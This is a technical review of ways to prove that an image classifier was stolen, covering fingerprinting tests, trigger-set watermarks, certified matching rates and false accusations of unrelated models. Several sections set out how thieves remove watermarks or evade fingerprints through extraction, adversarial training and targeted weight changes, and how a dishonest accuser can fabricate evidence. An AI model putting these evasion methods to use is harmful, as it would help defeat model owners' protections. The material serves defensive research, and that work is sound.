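| Threshold | | 0.816 | 0.537 |

Both distances separated all 30 fine-tuned, retrained and pruned copies from 24 independent models. The copies included the kinds on which IPGuard had failed. However, DeepJudge used images altered by projected gradient descent with the 3% limit, which survive fine-tuning much better than inputs closer to the boundary. Its advantage over IPGuard may come as much from these inputs as from the more forgiving count.

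Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that a better extracted copy has a lower distance and is easier to catch. They observed this for some attacks as extraction progressed, but it doesn't hold when different attacks are compared. The most accurate extracted copy on CIFAR-10 had the highest robustness distance, 0.715, while a copy from another attack had only 40.3% accuracy and a distance of 0.497.

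Such a poor model gets about 60% of ordinary images wrong, so a fairly low distance may show only that it is bad at the task. An unrelated model of the same quality might have about the same distance. DeepJudge's experiments can't rule this out, because all the independent models had the same architecture as the protected model and, on CIFAR-10, almost the same accuracy.

Neither distance detected the adversarially trained copies, which looked slightly less like the original than independent models did. Chen, Wang and colleagues were able to detect these copies by building new test inputs from images the protected model was unsure about, instead of images it classified confidently. They suggest that uncertain images already lie near the decision boundary, so a small change can still push them across it after adversarial training.

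Keeping the inputs secret also matters, because a thief who knows the exact test images can train copies that escape detection. Such copies had a robustness distance of 0.985, but a fresh set of inputs exposed them again. IPGuard's matching rate fell to 1.2% in a similar test.

DeepJudge has four more distances for an owner who can see inside the suspect model. They compare the outputs of individual neurons and whole layers, and whether each neuron is active. For copies with adversarial training, the average difference in neuron output was 0.68, below the threshold of 1.79, while independent models scored about 3.1. The other three distances also caught these copies. These measures are hard to evade because adversarial training changes a model's answers much more than its inner workings. However, an owner who can only query a rival's public service can't use them.

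### Comparing probabilities

The Jensen-Shannon distance can distinguish a near miss from a real difference. For one input, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the two models assign to the labels, and let *m* be the average of *p* and *q*. The distance is

½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ),

where the sums run over all the labels. It is zero if the models give identical probabilities and about 0.69 if they have no label in common. The owner averages it over the test inputs.

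Suppose the protected model gives an image probabilities of 0.48 for "truck", 0.47 for "frog" and 0.05 for "ship". After light fine-tuning, a copy gives 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05. An independent model gives 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Both suspect models predict "frog" and the protected model predicts "truck", so the matching rate counts a mismatch for each. But the Jensen-Shannon distance from the protected model is about 0.0002 for the copy and 0.14 for the independent model.

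The owner needs the suspect model's full probabilities, which a thief can refuse to provide. Having them also doesn't solve the problem of adversarial training, which changes the probabilities along with the labels.

### Comparing pairs of inputs

SAC, from Guan and colleagues, compares which inputs get similar outputs from each model, rather than comparing the two models' answers to each input directly. The owner sends *n* images to each model and calculates how similar the model's label probabilities are for every pair of images. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are the same and close to 0 when they put most of their weight on different labels. This gives an *n* × *n* table for each model. The SAC distance is the average absolute difference between the two tables, and the owner flags a suspect whose distance is below a threshold.

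If the service returns only labels, the owner gives most of the probability to the returned label and spreads the rest evenly over all the labels. The similarity between two images then has one value if they get the same label and a lower value if they don't. The distance between two models is therefore proportional to the share of image pairs that one model puts in the same class and the other puts in different classes.

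The SAC distance helps when a thief adapts a stolen model to a new task with different labels. Suppose the protected model labels four images "truck", "truck", "ship" and "frog", and the adapted copy labels them "A", "A", "B" and "C". The matching rate is zero because none of the labels match, but the SAC distance is zero because both models group the images in the same way.

Guan and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for CIFAR-10 models adapted to classes from CIFAR-100 when the service returned probabilities. When it returned only labels, the AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained only the last layer and 0.0 if the thief had retrained every layer. An AUC of 0.0 means that every stolen copy scored as less suspicious than every independent model. Labels were enough to detect stolen models that kept the original classes, including extracted models with adversarial training, for which the AUC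 stayed at 1.00.

SAC can use misclassified photographs, as in SAC-w, or images made by pasting part of one photograph into another and flipping the result. The pasted images took 4.45 seconds to prepare. SAC-w took about 40 minutes because it has to train surrogate models, and conferrable examples took seven hours. For extracted models with adversarial training, SAC with pasted images had an AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.54 and 0.65 for IPGuard. SAC-w failed only when a thief had pruned more than about 60% of the neurons, and by then the copy was much less accurate than independent models.

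These figures come from Guan and colleagues' own benchmark, and Godinot and colleagues found that its models suit SAC especially well. SAC's detection rate of 0.59 for models extracted from labels, including the flower and dog models, is probably a better guide to how it would do elsewhere.

*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pasted images with JPEG-compressed photographs, chosen after comparing 14 kinds of image corruption. A thief has little reason to suspect these queries because they look like any other compressed photograph. For models that recognise facial expressions, the AUC was 0.92 for extraction from labels and 0.93 when the thief added adversarial training. IPGuard scored 0.61 and 0.36, so after adversarial training the stolen models matched less often than the independent ones.

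They also tested a fixed threshold, set at the most suspicious score among four independent models. They measured the results by F1 score, which combines the share of copies caught with the share of accusations that are correct. For fully fine-tuned copies, both methods had an AUC of 1.00, but the F1 score was 0.95 for SAC and 0.87 for IPGuard. If an owner tested 20 copies and 20 independent models and caught every copy, these scores would correspond to two false accusations with SAC and six with IPGuard. Four models are evidently too few to set a threshold, even for a method that ranks the suspects perfectly.

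The same work extends SAC to face verification, where a service reports only whether two photographs show the same person, so there is no class label to match. The owner pairs a compressed photograph with 50 other photographs of that person and uses the 50 yes-or-no answers in place of the probabilities. SAC's average AUC across five kinds of theft was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for IPGuard adapted to the task.

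### Measuring shared information

FBI, the method of Maho and colleagues, measures how much the suspect's answers reveal about the protected model's answers. The quantity is called mutual information. If *x* is an answer from the protected model and *y* is one from the suspect, it is

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))],

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of inputs that produce both answers. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent.

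With one label per query, FBI compares only which images each model got right. Suppose each model is right on 50 of 100 images. If they are both right or both wrong on 90 images, the mutual information between their results is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If that happens on only 50 images, it is zero. Below 50, the mutual information rises again, unlike the matching rate. It is back to 0.53 bits at 10 images, because when one model is right, the other is usually wrong.

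Ignoring which labels the models predict also loses evidence, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. Independent models can score highly too. If two of them had an error consistency κ of 0.7 on these 100 images, about what Meding and colleagues found for unrelated ImageNet networks, both would be right or both wrong on 85 of them. Their mutual information would be 0.39 bits, not far below the copy's 0.53. FBI therefore depends heavily on the choice of images and on a threshold based on real independent models.

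FBI doesn't need probabilities, but it can use more than one label per image. Maho and colleagues studied services that return the three or five most likely labels in order, as many image classifiers do. When they calculated the distances between their ImageNet networks, altered versions mostly clustered around their own original, with some confusions. In a direct comparison, FBI detected altered models significantly more accurately than two earlier methods.

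The ten types of change included pruning, fine-tuning, adversarial retraining, and compressing or blurring each input image. Maho and colleagues allowed a stolen copy to lose up to 15% of the original model's accuracy, so some copies were quite heavily altered. But they assumed that the thief couldn't retrain a model extensively or build one from scratch, which excludes most extraction. Their results therefore provide evidence about modified copies but little about the thefts that are hardest to detect.

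### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved both the inputs and the score. Liu and Zhong changed only the inputs and got high scores against extraction, which suggests that the matching rate can still work when the inputs suit the type of theft. They also tested their generated images on a traffic-sign dataset and on copies with 1% to 99% of the weights pruned.

*LiteGuard*, from 2026, replaces the matching rate with a learned score. Each test input has its own small verifier, which multiplies the suspect's output for every label by a learned weight and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The owner adjusts the input and the weights together until this number is high for the protected model and its training checkpoints and low for an independent model and its checkpoints. To test a suspect, the owner averages the numbers from 100 inputs and flags the suspect if the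 average exceeds a threshold.

The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-100 for 15 copies of each kind and 100 independent models of nine designs. None of these models, apart from the protected model, was used to build LiteGuard's inputs. ADV-TRA, a method from 2024, uses sequences of adversarial examples that cross the boundary instead of single examples.

| Change to the copy | IPGuard | ADV-TRA | LiteGuard |
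|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Added noise, then fine-tuning | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.986 |
| Pruning | 0.742 | 0.887 | 0.955 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.653 | 0.897 | 0.975 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.869 | 0.980 |
| Distillation | 0.581 | 0.816 | 0.786 |

LiteGuard detected adversarially fine-tuned copies almost as well as ordinary fine-tuned ones, even though its only training examples of stolen models were checkpoints of the protected model. The copies in this test still started from the protected model's weights, which makes them easier to recognise than an extracted model with adversarial training. LiteGuard also needs the suspect's full output, so in this form it would not work on a service that returns only labels.

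Distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the protected model's outputs, remained the hardest case for LiteGuard. LiteGuard's AUC against distillation was 0.786, so about one time in five, a randomly chosen distilled copy looked less suspicious than a randomly chosen independent model. For networks that predict a protein property as a number, with no labels to match, the AUC was 0.534, hardly better than guessing.

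## What does the matching rate show once a watermark has been removed?

A thief can alter a copy of a watermarked model so that it no longer reproduces the labels assigned to the trigger images but still classifies ordinary images well. The copy's matching rate on the trigger images is then no higher than that of a model that never had the watermark, so the owner wrongly concludes that it wasn't stolen.

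### Checking a watermark is a matching-rate test

The score in a watermark check is the usual *m*/*n*, though papers call it watermark accuracy, trigger set recall or watermark success rate. The only difference from a fingerprint test is that the owner compares the suspect's labels with labels chosen before training, rather than with the protected model's predictions.

The two sets of labels are the same only if the protected model has learned every trigger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) embedded 11 kinds of watermark in networks for five image datasets. Most of the networks learned over 99% of their triggers, but one CIFAR-10 model learned only 15.5%, so even an exact copy of it would get a low score.

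The threshold depends on how the owner chose the labels. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, made 100 trigger sets of 100 inputs for each kind of watermark and tested them on 30 independent CIFAR-10 models. They set each threshold so that an independent model would exceed it about 5% of the time. For the random labels used by Adi and colleagues, the threshold was 15%, close to the 14.9% expected from chance. With ten classes, a model that matches only by chance matches 10 of 100 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3, which puts the threshold at 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 14.9.

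On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the threshold for the same watermark was 0.66%, so a single match in 100 would flag a model. That threshold is too low, because about 9.5% of independent models would get at least one match by chance. If the owner requires two matches, that share falls to about 0.5%.

Another watermark in the study, Frontier Stitching, had a threshold of 53% on CIFAR-10. Its triggers are altered images with their correct labels, and half of them never fooled the protected model, so independent models classify many of them correctly. A score of 50% is therefore not evidence of theft with Frontier Stitching, although it would be overwhelming evidence with a watermark that uses random labels.

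### A missed copy, and a removal that leaves no trace

In an example with invented numbers, an owner trains a ten-class model on 100 triggers with random labels and sets the threshold at 20 matches. A thief steals the model and removes the watermark. The resulting copy matches on 8 triggers and agrees with the protected model on 96% of ordinary test images.

| Suspect model (illustration) | Matches on 100 triggers | Agreement on ordinary images |
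|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 100 | 100% |
| Stripped copy | 8 | 96% |
| Independent model | 10 | 95% |

The owner misses the copy whose watermark was removed because its 8 matching labels fall below the threshold of 20. Lowering the threshold to 8 would not help, since about four in five independent models would reach it by chance.

The matching rate on ordinary images can't reveal that someone removed a watermark, because the triggers are not among those images. A copy can stop giving the watermark's labels on all the triggers without changing its label on any ordinary image. Even if the owner mixed the 100 triggers into 10,000 ordinary images, losing the match on 92 of them would lower the matching rate by only 0.9 percentage points. High agreement on ordinary images combined with a low trigger score isn't suspicious either, because any accurate independent model has both.

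*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports tests on copies extracted from several watermarked CIFAR-10 models, using 25,000 queries for each. Two of the copies agreed with their originals on about 91.5% of ordinary test images, but one gave the assigned label for 99.7% of its triggers and the other for only 43%. A third copy agreed with its original on 87% of ordinary images but gave the assigned label for only 10% of its triggers, the same rate as a model that never had the watermark.

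### How well watermarks survive

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against a large collection of attacks. An owner can check eight of them through the model's answers and the other three only by looking inside the model. A watermark counted as removed if the copy scored below the threshold and lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. None of the eleven withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, removal lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the most resistant watermark and by at most two for the others. No single attack removed all eleven from the ImageNet models, but a combination of two did.

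These attacks need little computing time. Extracting an ImageNet model with one kind of attack took 23 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $10. The data requirement was harder to meet, because successful extraction on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 images of the right kind.

Extraction can destroy a watermark even if the thief doesn't know it exists. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a model that gave the secret label for 100% of its triggers, then extracted three copies by different methods. All three copies gave that label for less than 1% of the triggers. The researchers explain that the triggers are irrelevant to the model's task, so the thief's queries don't transfer the watermark. One of the three methods generally produced very inaccurate copies, so the loss of the watermark matters less for that method.

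Whether a watermark survives extraction depends on the watermark and on the images the thief sends to the model. When Lukas, Jiang and colleagues extracted CIFAR-10 models using images from a different domain, almost all the watermarks survived.

Whether a watermark counts as removed also depends on the threshold. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 55 watermarked models, one for each combination of watermark and dataset, and ignored copies that lost more than five points of accuracy. At a threshold of 10%, 19 of the watermarks failed, compared with 36 at 80%. For example, a CIFAR-10 copy with a watermark of the kind Adi and colleagues designed still matched on 60% of its triggers. An owner using an 80% threshold would miss this copy, but the 15% threshold based on chance would catch it. High thresholds are therefore a poor choice for random labels.

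Watermarks were easier to remove when the thief knew which kind the owner had used, even without knowing the triggers. One CIFAR-10 model kept 99% of its trigger labels after ordinary fine-tuning but only 17% after an attack designed for its kind of watermark.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Neural Dehydration* that a thief with the model's weights needs little data to remove its watermark. They tested ten watermarks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and counted a removal as successful if the copy kept at least 90% of the original's accuracy. With 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their attack removed all ten from the CIFAR-10 models. With 2,000 unlabelled images from another dataset, it removed nine. With no images, it removed all five watermarks whose triggers share a single label.

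The 90% standard is looser than a five-point limit on accuracy loss, which two of the ten removals would have failed. One of these, the removal of Adi and colleagues' watermark, lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 86.0%. Six of the ten removals lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The scores in *Neural Dehydration* are also easy to misread, because Lu and colleagues rescaled them so that 50% always marks the threshold. For example, the watermark of Adi and colleagues ended with a rescaled score of 49.3%, which would mean about 14 matches in 100 if the true threshold was 15%.

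Xiao and colleagues used their own attack, WRK, against watermarks that resist other kinds of removal. The thief had the weights and 5% of the data for the model's task. The table shows the share of triggers that got the assigned label in their CIFAR-10 tests.

| Watermark | Model without the watermark | Protected model | Copy after WRK | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.9% | 8.8% | 92.0%, 91.4% |
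| MBW | 10.0% | 100% | 4.0% | 73.8%, 82.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% | 7.6% | 85.9%, 85.5% |
| Blend | 1.5% | 99.9% | 9.8% | 93.6%, 92.4% |

A threshold of 20% would miss all four copies. The paper states that WRK brought every score below that of a model without the watermark, but its figures contradict this for MEA-Defender and Blend. Copies stripped of these two watermarks still matched on 8% to 10% of the triggers, compared with 1% to 2% for models that never had the watermark. An owner who had measured enough independent models to justify a threshold of 5% would catch both copies.

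Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model barely learned the EWE watermark, so results for the same watermark can vary greatly between implementations.

### Tying the watermark to the main task

Copies may lose a watermark because its triggers are irrelevant to the task, so an owner can try to make the triggers relevant. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds each trigger from four ordinary images of different classes, shrunk and joined into one picture. All the triggers get the same label, the one to which a model without the watermark assigns the lowest probability. During training, the owner also pushes the model's outputs for the triggers towards its outputs for ordinary images with that label. A thief who copies how the model performs its ordinary task should then copy the watermark too.

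The owner keeps only triggers that get the secret label from both the protected model and a practice copy, but not from a model without the watermark. From these, the owner selects the 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident.

Yang, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 20% after testing many models with and without the watermark. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, models without the watermark scored 0%, while copies extracted from labels alone scored between 31.5% and 100%.

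The separation is less impressive than it looks, partly because the selection step discards any trigger that gets the secret label from the unwatermarked model, which guarantees that model a score of zero. Its score before selection was still very low, at 0.07% on CIFAR-10. Some of the extracted copies were also nearly useless. The one that scored 31.5% had an accuracy of 14%, compared with 51% for the original, and a CIFAR-10 copy that scored 97% was only 17% accurate. Since all the triggers share one label, a broken model that returned this label for everything would score 100%. A CIFAR-10 copy that matched on 74.7% of the triggers is better evidence, because it was 67% accurate, compared with 86% for the original.

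DeepTracer's watermark also survived fine-tuning and pruning. The lowest score after fine-tuning a protected model was 56.7%, and pruning removed the watermark only when the model no longer worked. However, MEA-Defender also builds its triggers from ordinary images, using two classes instead of four, and WRK reduced its score from 96.5% to 7.6%. Linking a watermark to the model's main task in this way therefore doesn't guarantee that it will survive an attack. DeepTracer links the two more closely, but only a test against an attack like WRK could show whether that protects the watermark.

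Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy. They argue that if a trigger is an altered version of an ordinary image, the model must have a decision boundary between the two, which a thief can attack. Their watermark instead teaches the model an artificial class of assorted images from outside its task. When a thief tries to remove the watermark, many of these images switch to the same other label. The owner therefore measures the share of images with either the watermark's label or that second label.

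In one CIFAR-10 test, WRK lowered the plain matching rate from 100% to 19.6%, just under a 20% threshold, but the model still grouped the images together. In the main experiments, CIFAR-10 copies that had undergone both extraction and WRK had combined scores of 75% to 79%, compared with 12% for models without the watermark. The lowest score for copies across five datasets was 64.7%, although the paper's abstract gives the minimum as 70.15%. The owner should fix the second label in advance, because choosing the most common one afterwards would also raise the scores of innocent models.

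### Can fingerprint inputs still identify the copy?

An owner can also fingerprint a watermarked model. If the thief's changes alter how the copy responds to the triggers but leave the decision boundary around the fingerprint inputs in place, the copy will still match the original on those inputs. In the illustration above, the copy might match on 80 of 100 fingerprint inputs while independent models match on fewer than 15. The owner would then have evidence of copying even though the watermark check failed, but no evidence that the copy once contained a watermark.

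Often the same alteration makes both the matching rate and the watermark fail to identify a copy. The fine-tuning and pruning that defeated IPGuard in the tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues also lowered the watermark's trigger score too far to identify the copies.

Jiang and colleagues found that matches on either kind of input can outlast matches on the other. They fine-tuned protected models for 50 passes through half of the training data, which left the models' accuracy high. They then compared the models' matching rates with the highest rate among 50 independent models.

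| Dataset | Triggers: fine-tuned copy | Triggers: highest independent model | Fingerprints: fine-tuned copy | Fingerprints: highest independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-100, the fingerprint inputs no longer distinguished the copy from an independent model, but the watermark still did.

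If the thief removed the watermark by extraction, the owner needs fingerprint inputs that extracted models still label as the protected model does, and they mostly don't do this for IPGuard's inputs. If the thief used adversarial training, natural images that the protected model misclassifies are a better choice. WRK shifts decision boundaries over a wide area, so it would probably make many inputs close to them useless as fingerprints.

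A thief who knows the exact test inputs can spoil either kind. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a small change to the weights, aimed at those inputs, reduced the matching rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero while keeping the model accurate. Fine-tuning had moved the weights about eight times as far but left the rate above 0.6. If the inputs leak, the owner can make new fingerprint inputs but can't add new triggers to a model the thief already has. The owner can only keep some of the original triggers in reserve.

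### What IPCert guarantees

These results come from particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. Jiang and colleagues instead use IPCert to prove a minimum matching rate for any sufficiently small change to the weights, even if the thief knows the method and all the test inputs.

The owner makes 10,000 copies of the suspect model and adds small random changes, or noise, to the weights of each. For every trigger or fingerprint input, the owner takes the label that most of these copies return. The matching rate is the share of inputs for which this majority label matches the expected label.

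A label that wins by a large majority is hard to overturn. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ a lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and *p*₂ an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. The majority label can't change as long as the thief moves the weights by less than

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a move is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If σ is 1, *p*₁ is 0.90 and *p*₂ is 0.10, then *r* is about 1.28.

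The owner calculates *r* for every input on the protected model. If 70 of 100 inputs have the right majority label and an *r* above 1, then no change of size 1 or less can lower the matching rate below 0.70. Jiang and colleagues call this minimum the certified matching rate. It holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the owner estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy models.

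For a CIFAR-10 watermark, all the trigger labels were safe against weight changes of up to 1.25, but ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 15.8, more than twelve times as far. More favourable triggers could not have closed this gap, because with 10,000 noisy versions and the confidence level that Jiang and colleagues chose, *r* can't exceed about 3.1σ even if every version returns the same label. They set σ to 1 for watermarks, which limits *r* to about 3.1. For fingerprints they set it to 0.01, which limits *r* to about 0.031, roughly one five-hundredth of the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights.

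| Change by the thief | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights smaller than the bound | Yes, whatever method the thief used |
| Pruning | Only if the deleted weights are small enough in total |
| Fine-tuning like that in the tests | No, the weights move too far |
| Extraction into a new model | No, the new weights don't start from the original's |
| A different architecture | No, the two sets of weights can't be compared one by one |
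| Altering or refusing the owner's queries | No, the weights stay the same but the answers change |

A larger change doesn't necessarily defeat IPCert. In tests with fine-tuned and distilled copies, it gave higher matching rates than an earlier method with a similar guarantee. But these results, like those for any other watermark, cover only the changes tested. The guarantee also doesn't limit false accusations, though in an experiment none of 50 independent CIFAR-10 models matched on more than 15% of the inputs.

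IPCert requires adding noise to the suspect model's weights, so the owner can't run it through a rival's public service. Anyone with access to those weights could also compare them directly with the original's. A copy close enough for the guarantee to apply would have weights far closer to the original's than any of the fine-tuned copies did, so this comparison should expose the copy without a watermark.

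## When does the test accuse an unrelated model?

The test can flag an unrelated model because it and the accuser's model learned from the same data, share a weakness, or started from the same public network. An accuser can also cheat by choosing inputs for which nearly every model will predict the same label.

### Shared data and architecture

Companies working on the same problem often train standard architectures on the same public data. Ordinary test images are the worst inputs for telling the resulting models apart. Natural images that the protected model misclassifies work better, but unrelated models may still share about half of those mistakes.

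Researchers call independent models that share data or architecture with the protected model "homologous". Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to distinguish homologous models from extracted copies. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of noise that makes a model mislabel almost any image. The owner computes one for the protected model, sends the suspect model 100 images with and without the noise, and records how the outputs change. A small network, trained on five extracted copies and five homologous models, converts these changes into a similarity score.

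The protected model was trained on half of a dataset, and each look-alike was trained on an equally large sample that overlapped with that half. On CIFAR-10, extracted copies of four designs scored about 0.99 on average, while look-alikes of the same designs averaged between 0.05 and 0.30. The gap was narrower on Tiny-ImageNet, with copies at 0.73 to 0.82 and look-alikes at 0.24 to 0.29. The AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. When the suspect returned only its top result, the gap was smaller but still present.

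The decision rule is less reliable than the scores it uses. Peng and colleagues flag a suspect if its average score is significantly higher than the average for look-alikes. Some look-alikes are bound to be more similar to the protected model than average, and with enough queries the rule would flag them too. It flagged none in their tests, which used 20 sets of responses per suspect.

In *DeepCore*, Sun, Zhang and Li tested this method and several others on a harder collection. They compared a protected ResNet with 21 look-alikes (ten ResNets and 11 DenseNets) that shared anywhere from none to all of its training data. They also made 80 stolen copies by fine-tuning, pruning, adversarial training and extraction.

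Unlike IPGuard, which uses images near the decision boundary, their own method uses images far from it. The owner alters an image until the protected model is as confident as possible in one class, then compares the raw scores that the protected and suspect models give for that class. One image per class is enough, so a CIFAR-10 test takes ten queries. For one class, the protected model's score reached 67. The copies' scores were on average 41 points lower and the look-alikes' 59 points lower.

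| Method | Missed copies, CIFAR-10 | False accusations, CIFAR-10 | Missed copies, CIFAR-100 | False accusations, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFinger | 7% | 65% | 14% | 94% |
| SAC with misclassified images | 5% | 20% | 23% | 43% |
| SAC with pasted images | 21% | 10% | 61% | 52% |
| Universal perturbations | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepCore, comparing pairs of inputs | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

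MetaFinger also places its inputs well inside the region for each label, yet it flagged most of the look-alikes, so depth alone doesn't prevent false accusations. DeepCore relies on the size of the scores, so it can't be used on a service that returns only labels.

DeepCore's false accusation rate of zero is also uncertain. With none of 21 look-alikes flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. Sun and colleagues also chose their thresholds based on existing models' scores, to separate the two groups as well as possible.

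### Adversarial examples that fool many models

Altered images that fool one network often fool others. This happens more often if the owner pushes the images further past the decision boundary, as with conferrable examples, where independent models matched 42% to 75% of the labels. It also happens more often if the owner accepts whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

Tests that use inputs close to the boundary can also accuse unrelated models. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on photographs of flowers and of dogs, and derived 12 copies from each of the four resulting protected models. They compared each protected model with the 36 copies derived from the other three, making 144 comparisons between unrelated models. IPGuard wrongly reported theft in 30.6% of them and SAC in 39.6%.

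Only a third of these comparisons were between models derived from the same dataset. If most of IPGuard's errors occurred in that third, its false accusation rate among real competitors was much higher than 30.6%. None of the comparisons were between models with both the same data and the same architecture, which would have been the hardest case.

### A common public starting point

Many developers now build a classifier by fine-tuning a large public model, such as CLIP, on their own images instead of training one from scratch. If two companies lawfully do this with the same public model, both classifiers inherit its features and probably many of its weaknesses.

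The worst inputs in this situation are those whose labels depend mainly on what the public model had already learned. Chen, Shen and colleagues used image pairs of this kind to identify a developer's starting network. An owner who used those pairs as evidence of theft would accuse everyone else who had started from that network.

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied false accusations among fine-tuned vision models. They began with dataset inference, an older ownership test that estimates how far images lie from the suspect model's decision boundary. A model's training images tend to lie further from its boundary than other images do. If the owner's training images lie unusually far from the suspect's boundary, the owner concludes that the suspect learned from them, directly or through the protected model.

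Researchers split CIFAR-10's training images into two separate parts, then fine-tuned a public ResNet18 on one part and a public VGG16 on the other. The two models were unrelated, but dataset inference flagged each as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. It also flagged a VGG16 that had been fine-tuned on noisy images and was only 63.5% accurate. The tiny p-values rule out sampling chance, but similar training images can produce the same effect without theft.

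Holmes tries to subtract what similar models have in common. The owner makes two extra models:

1. The owner takes the protected model and the 10% of training images it has learned best, adds a small mark to those images, gives them all one arbitrary label, and fine-tunes the model on the altered data. The result still classifies ordinary images well but has lost much of what was peculiar to the original.
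2. The owner fine-tunes the public model again, leaving out the half of the training images that the protected model learned best. This model stands in for an honest rival.
3. The owner subtracts the first extra model's output probabilities from those of the protected model, and does the same for the stand-in. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets of differences apart.
4. The owner calculates the same differences for the suspect on 100 images. If the classifier assigns significantly more of them to the protected model than to the stand-in, the owner flags the suspect.

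In the main experiments, the protected models were versions of CLIP fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on 200 ImageNet classes. Holmes detected all six kinds of theft on both datasets, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴ or less. It cleared the independent model on each dataset, with p-values of 0.20 and 0.99. Dataset inference accused both independent models and missed two of the extracted copies on CIFAR-10. When Zhu and colleagues removed either of the extra models, Holmes also accused the independent model.

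However, the independent models in these experiments started from a different version of CLIP than the protected ones. The results therefore show that Holmes can avoid accusing an independent model trained on similar data, but they are much weaker evidence about models that two companies build from the same public model. Holmes also requires the suspect model's predicted probabilities.

An owner who relies on matching labels can take a similar precaution before making an accusation, by fine-tuning the public model several times on comparable data and discarding any input on which these controls give the protected model's label. The protected model's labels on the remaining inputs depend on what the owner's own fine-tuning added. A thief's further fine-tuning may well change exactly that part of the model, so the owner would probably miss more copies.

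### Can behaviour define theft?

The common starting point also makes "stolen" harder to define. If two companies fine-tuned the same public model on the same public dataset with the same settings, including the random seed, they could end up with practically identical models. Their matching rate would be close to 1 on any inputs, even though neither company had taken anything from the other.

The papers' definitions depend on a model's history. Peng and colleagues define a pirated model as one trained on the protected model's answers, and Sun and colleagues define a look-alike as one that somebody else trained legally. Two models can behave identically even though one is pirated and the other is a look-alike.

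Tests differ in which part of a model's history they count as theft. Dataset inference treats a model as stolen if it learned from the owner's training data, even if its developer never used the owner's model. That may be reasonable for private medical scans, but for a public dataset it would count ordinary practice as theft. So behaviour alone doesn't clearly define "stolen". Behaviour can be evidence that one model derives from another, but only if the owner can rule out a common source, which gets harder the more the two models lawfully share.

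### How an accuser can cheat

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask what a dishonest owner could do. They imagine a judge who runs the accuser's inputs through the accuser's model and the suspect model. The judge accepts the claim if both models give the accuser's labels often enough and the accuser can prove that the evidence is older than the suspect model.

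To prove that the model, inputs and labels existed by a certain date, the accuser publishes a timestamped commitment, which is a short code computed from all three. The code reveals none of them, but the judge would notice if the accuser later changed any of them. This stops an accuser from examining a rival's finished model and then making inputs to fit it.

Requiring a timestamped commitment to the test inputs doesn't stop an accuser from making inputs that almost any model will mislabel in the same way. The accuser trains a model of their own and several independent ones on data like the competitor's, then alters each image until all of these models give it the same wrong label. If ten separately trained networks all label an altered image of a cat as a dog, another network probably will too, even one trained later. The accuser commits to these inputs before the competitor releases a model.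 When the competitor releases an unrelated model, its labels match the accuser's at a high rate, and the timestamp correctly shows that the inputs came first.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six schemes. Four were watermarks: the random labels of Adi and colleagues, EWE, a "blind" watermark whose triggers look like ordinary images, and DAWN, which plants wrong answers in a small share of a service's replies. The other two were conferrable examples and dataset inference. An accuser can falsely claim to have watermarked a model and submit adversarial examples as the trigger set.

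The test has three candidate thresholds for the matching rate. The lenient one is the highest rate among the judge's own independent models. The strict one is the lowest rate among copies that the judge makes by fine-tuning a protected model on its own answers. The middle one is an average of the two groups' rates.

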